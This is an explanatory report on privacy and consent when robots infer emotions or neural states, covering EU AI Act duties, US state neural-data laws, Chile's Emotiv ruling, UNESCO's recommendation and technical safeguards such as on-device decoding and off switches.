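Emotion recognition outside work and education counts as "high-risk", which brings duties on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed these duties to 2 December 2027. The Commission's draft guidelines give the example of a game that measures players' reactions in order to improve the product. A robot that learned from customers' faces would do much the same. EPD's *Intentionality Unlocked* reports that the final guidelines are due by the end of 2026.

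Since 2 August 2026, operators of emotion recognition systems have had to tell people about them, according to CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements*. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2026) states that operators must do this no later than a person's first exposure to the system, even if the software analyzes the recordings afterward. For a comparable system that estimates visitors' ages, it suggests a visible notice at every entrance to the room. The AI Act doesn't require the notice to explain why the system is there, though data protection law may. A notice also doesn't make an otherwise unlawful system lawful.

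#### The coffee robot's line on the floor

Stiber and colleagues taped a boundary on the floor around the coffee robot. Signs beside the boundary and on the doors leading to the hallway explained what the researchers were recording and that stepping over the tape meant agreeing to it. Customers also gave explicit consent on the touch screen before ordering, and the researchers kept recordings only of people who also completed a written form. A separate camera detected when someone entered the area, but the system didn't store its video.

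This gave passersby a real choice, because they could walk around the tape and get coffee elsewhere. But customers sometimes talked to people walking past, whose voices were recorded too, and the researchers had to exclude those voices from the analysis. The cameras also had a wide view to capture groups, so they could have recorded someone in the background who never approached the robot.

Customers also might not have read everything they agreed to. Those who read the consent form while waiting for their coffee had already agreed on the screen. Even people who read a form first can't foresee every reaction they will have. A customer may expect to be filmed collecting a drink but not mocking the robot in front of friends.

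The tape would work less well for a robot that moves around. If the boundary moved with the robot, people could end up inside it while standing still. In a workshop, the mechanic has to enter the area to do the job.

### Laws on neural data

Several American states protect brain data through consumer privacy laws, which differ in ways that matter for robots. Colorado and California passed the first of these laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025.

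Colorado's law (HB 24-1058) covers measurements of the central and peripheral nervous systems, so it could include both EEG and the muscle signals used with Baxter. Companies need consent to process this data. But the law protects data only if someone uses it, or intends to use it, for identification, so it may not cover data from a decoder that only detects surprise. The privacy act it amends also excludes people acting as employees, so it wouldn't protect the mechanic.

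California's law (SB 1223) covers neural data even when it isn't used to identify anyone, and it can protect employees of the larger businesses it applies to. It gives people a right to limit certain uses of their neural data, but doesn't generally require a company to ask for consent first. Its definition of neural data excludes anything inferred from nonneural information, so if a robot inferred the same surprise from a mechanic's EEG and from their face, only the inference from the EEG would count.

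Connecticut's law (SB 1295), whose neural-data provisions took effect in July 2026, requires consent but covers only data from the central nervous system, and it too excludes employees. Montana added neural data to its genetic privacy law (SB 163), which requires separate consent before a company discloses the data to others or uses it beyond the original purpose. Montana's law comes closest to treating recording and reuse as separate decisions.

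#### Chile and Emotiv

In 2021, Chile amended its constitution to require that the law especially protect brain activity and the information derived from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, later bought a headset from Emotiv, the company whose equipment the 2017 planning system used. He sued Emotiv, which stored his brain data on its servers and didn't let him export his recordings without a paid license.

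Emotiv argued that users accepted its terms and that it anonymized data before using it for research. In August 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ruled for Girardi, holding that research use required specific consent even for anonymized data, and ordered Emotiv to delete his information. The court also told the health and customs authorities to examine the device. Because Girardi was a consumer who could stop using the product, the case didn't settle whether employees can consent to recording by a helmet they are required to wear.

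#### UNESCO's recommendation

UNESCO's member states adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* in November 2025. It covers direct recordings of the nervous system, as well as other data, such as eye movements, when someone uses them to infer mental states. It therefore avoids the distinction California's law makes between a brain signal and a facial expression. The recommendation also warns against using neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity or profile them. It isn't binding, so the mechanic couldn't rely on it in court unless their country made it law.

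European privacy law may also change. EU lawmakers were still negotiating proposed amendments to the GDPR in 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### What technical safeguards can do

A headset could plausibly decode EEG itself and send the robot only a yes or no, since current decoders need little computing power. The employer would then hold much less data to leak or reuse. But the robot would still detect the mechanic's reaction, and if it stopped every time, everyone watching would know about the reaction too. An employer that controlled the headset's software could also change what the headset sends. Local processing doesn't necessarily help legally, because the European Commission classifies a smartwatch that infers moods as emotion recognition even if only the wearer sees the results.

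Discarding the raw data as soon as it is processed prevents people from searching it later for signs of illness or fatigue. This worked well for the coffee robot's proximity camera, which only had to detect that someone was there. It is harder with a surprise detector, which usually needs stored recordings for calibration. Deleting the recording also leaves the detector's conclusions in the log. If the log lists 12 moments of panic for the mechanic on Tuesday, the mechanic would need the original data to show that the detector was wrong. A robot could delete the log too, but then it would have trouble keeping track of what the mechanic had learned about it.

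A visible off switch lets people change their minds about being monitored during the day, unlike a form signed months earlier. It works best if monitoring is off by default and the robot remains usable without it. Even then, a manager may notice who uses the switch and wonder why. If monitoring prevents injuries, the employer has a good reason to forbid people from turning it off. In a group, one person's choice also can't count as consent from everyone in the camera's view.

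The robot can ask before it acts on an inference, as the assembly robot that detected facial reactions did. This protects the mechanic from some of the consequences of a false alarm, but the robot has already made the inference by the time it asks. The assembly robot also didn't tell people that their expression might have prompted its question. "You looked surprised. Did I do something unexpected?" would be more honest, though it could embarrass someone in front of colleagues. A person who feels pressure to agree with the robot may not correct it.

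For the workshop detour, the robot could avoid most of these problems by telling the mechanic about its arm before it sets off. It can already identify the route as unusual and explain this without recording the mechanic's reaction.
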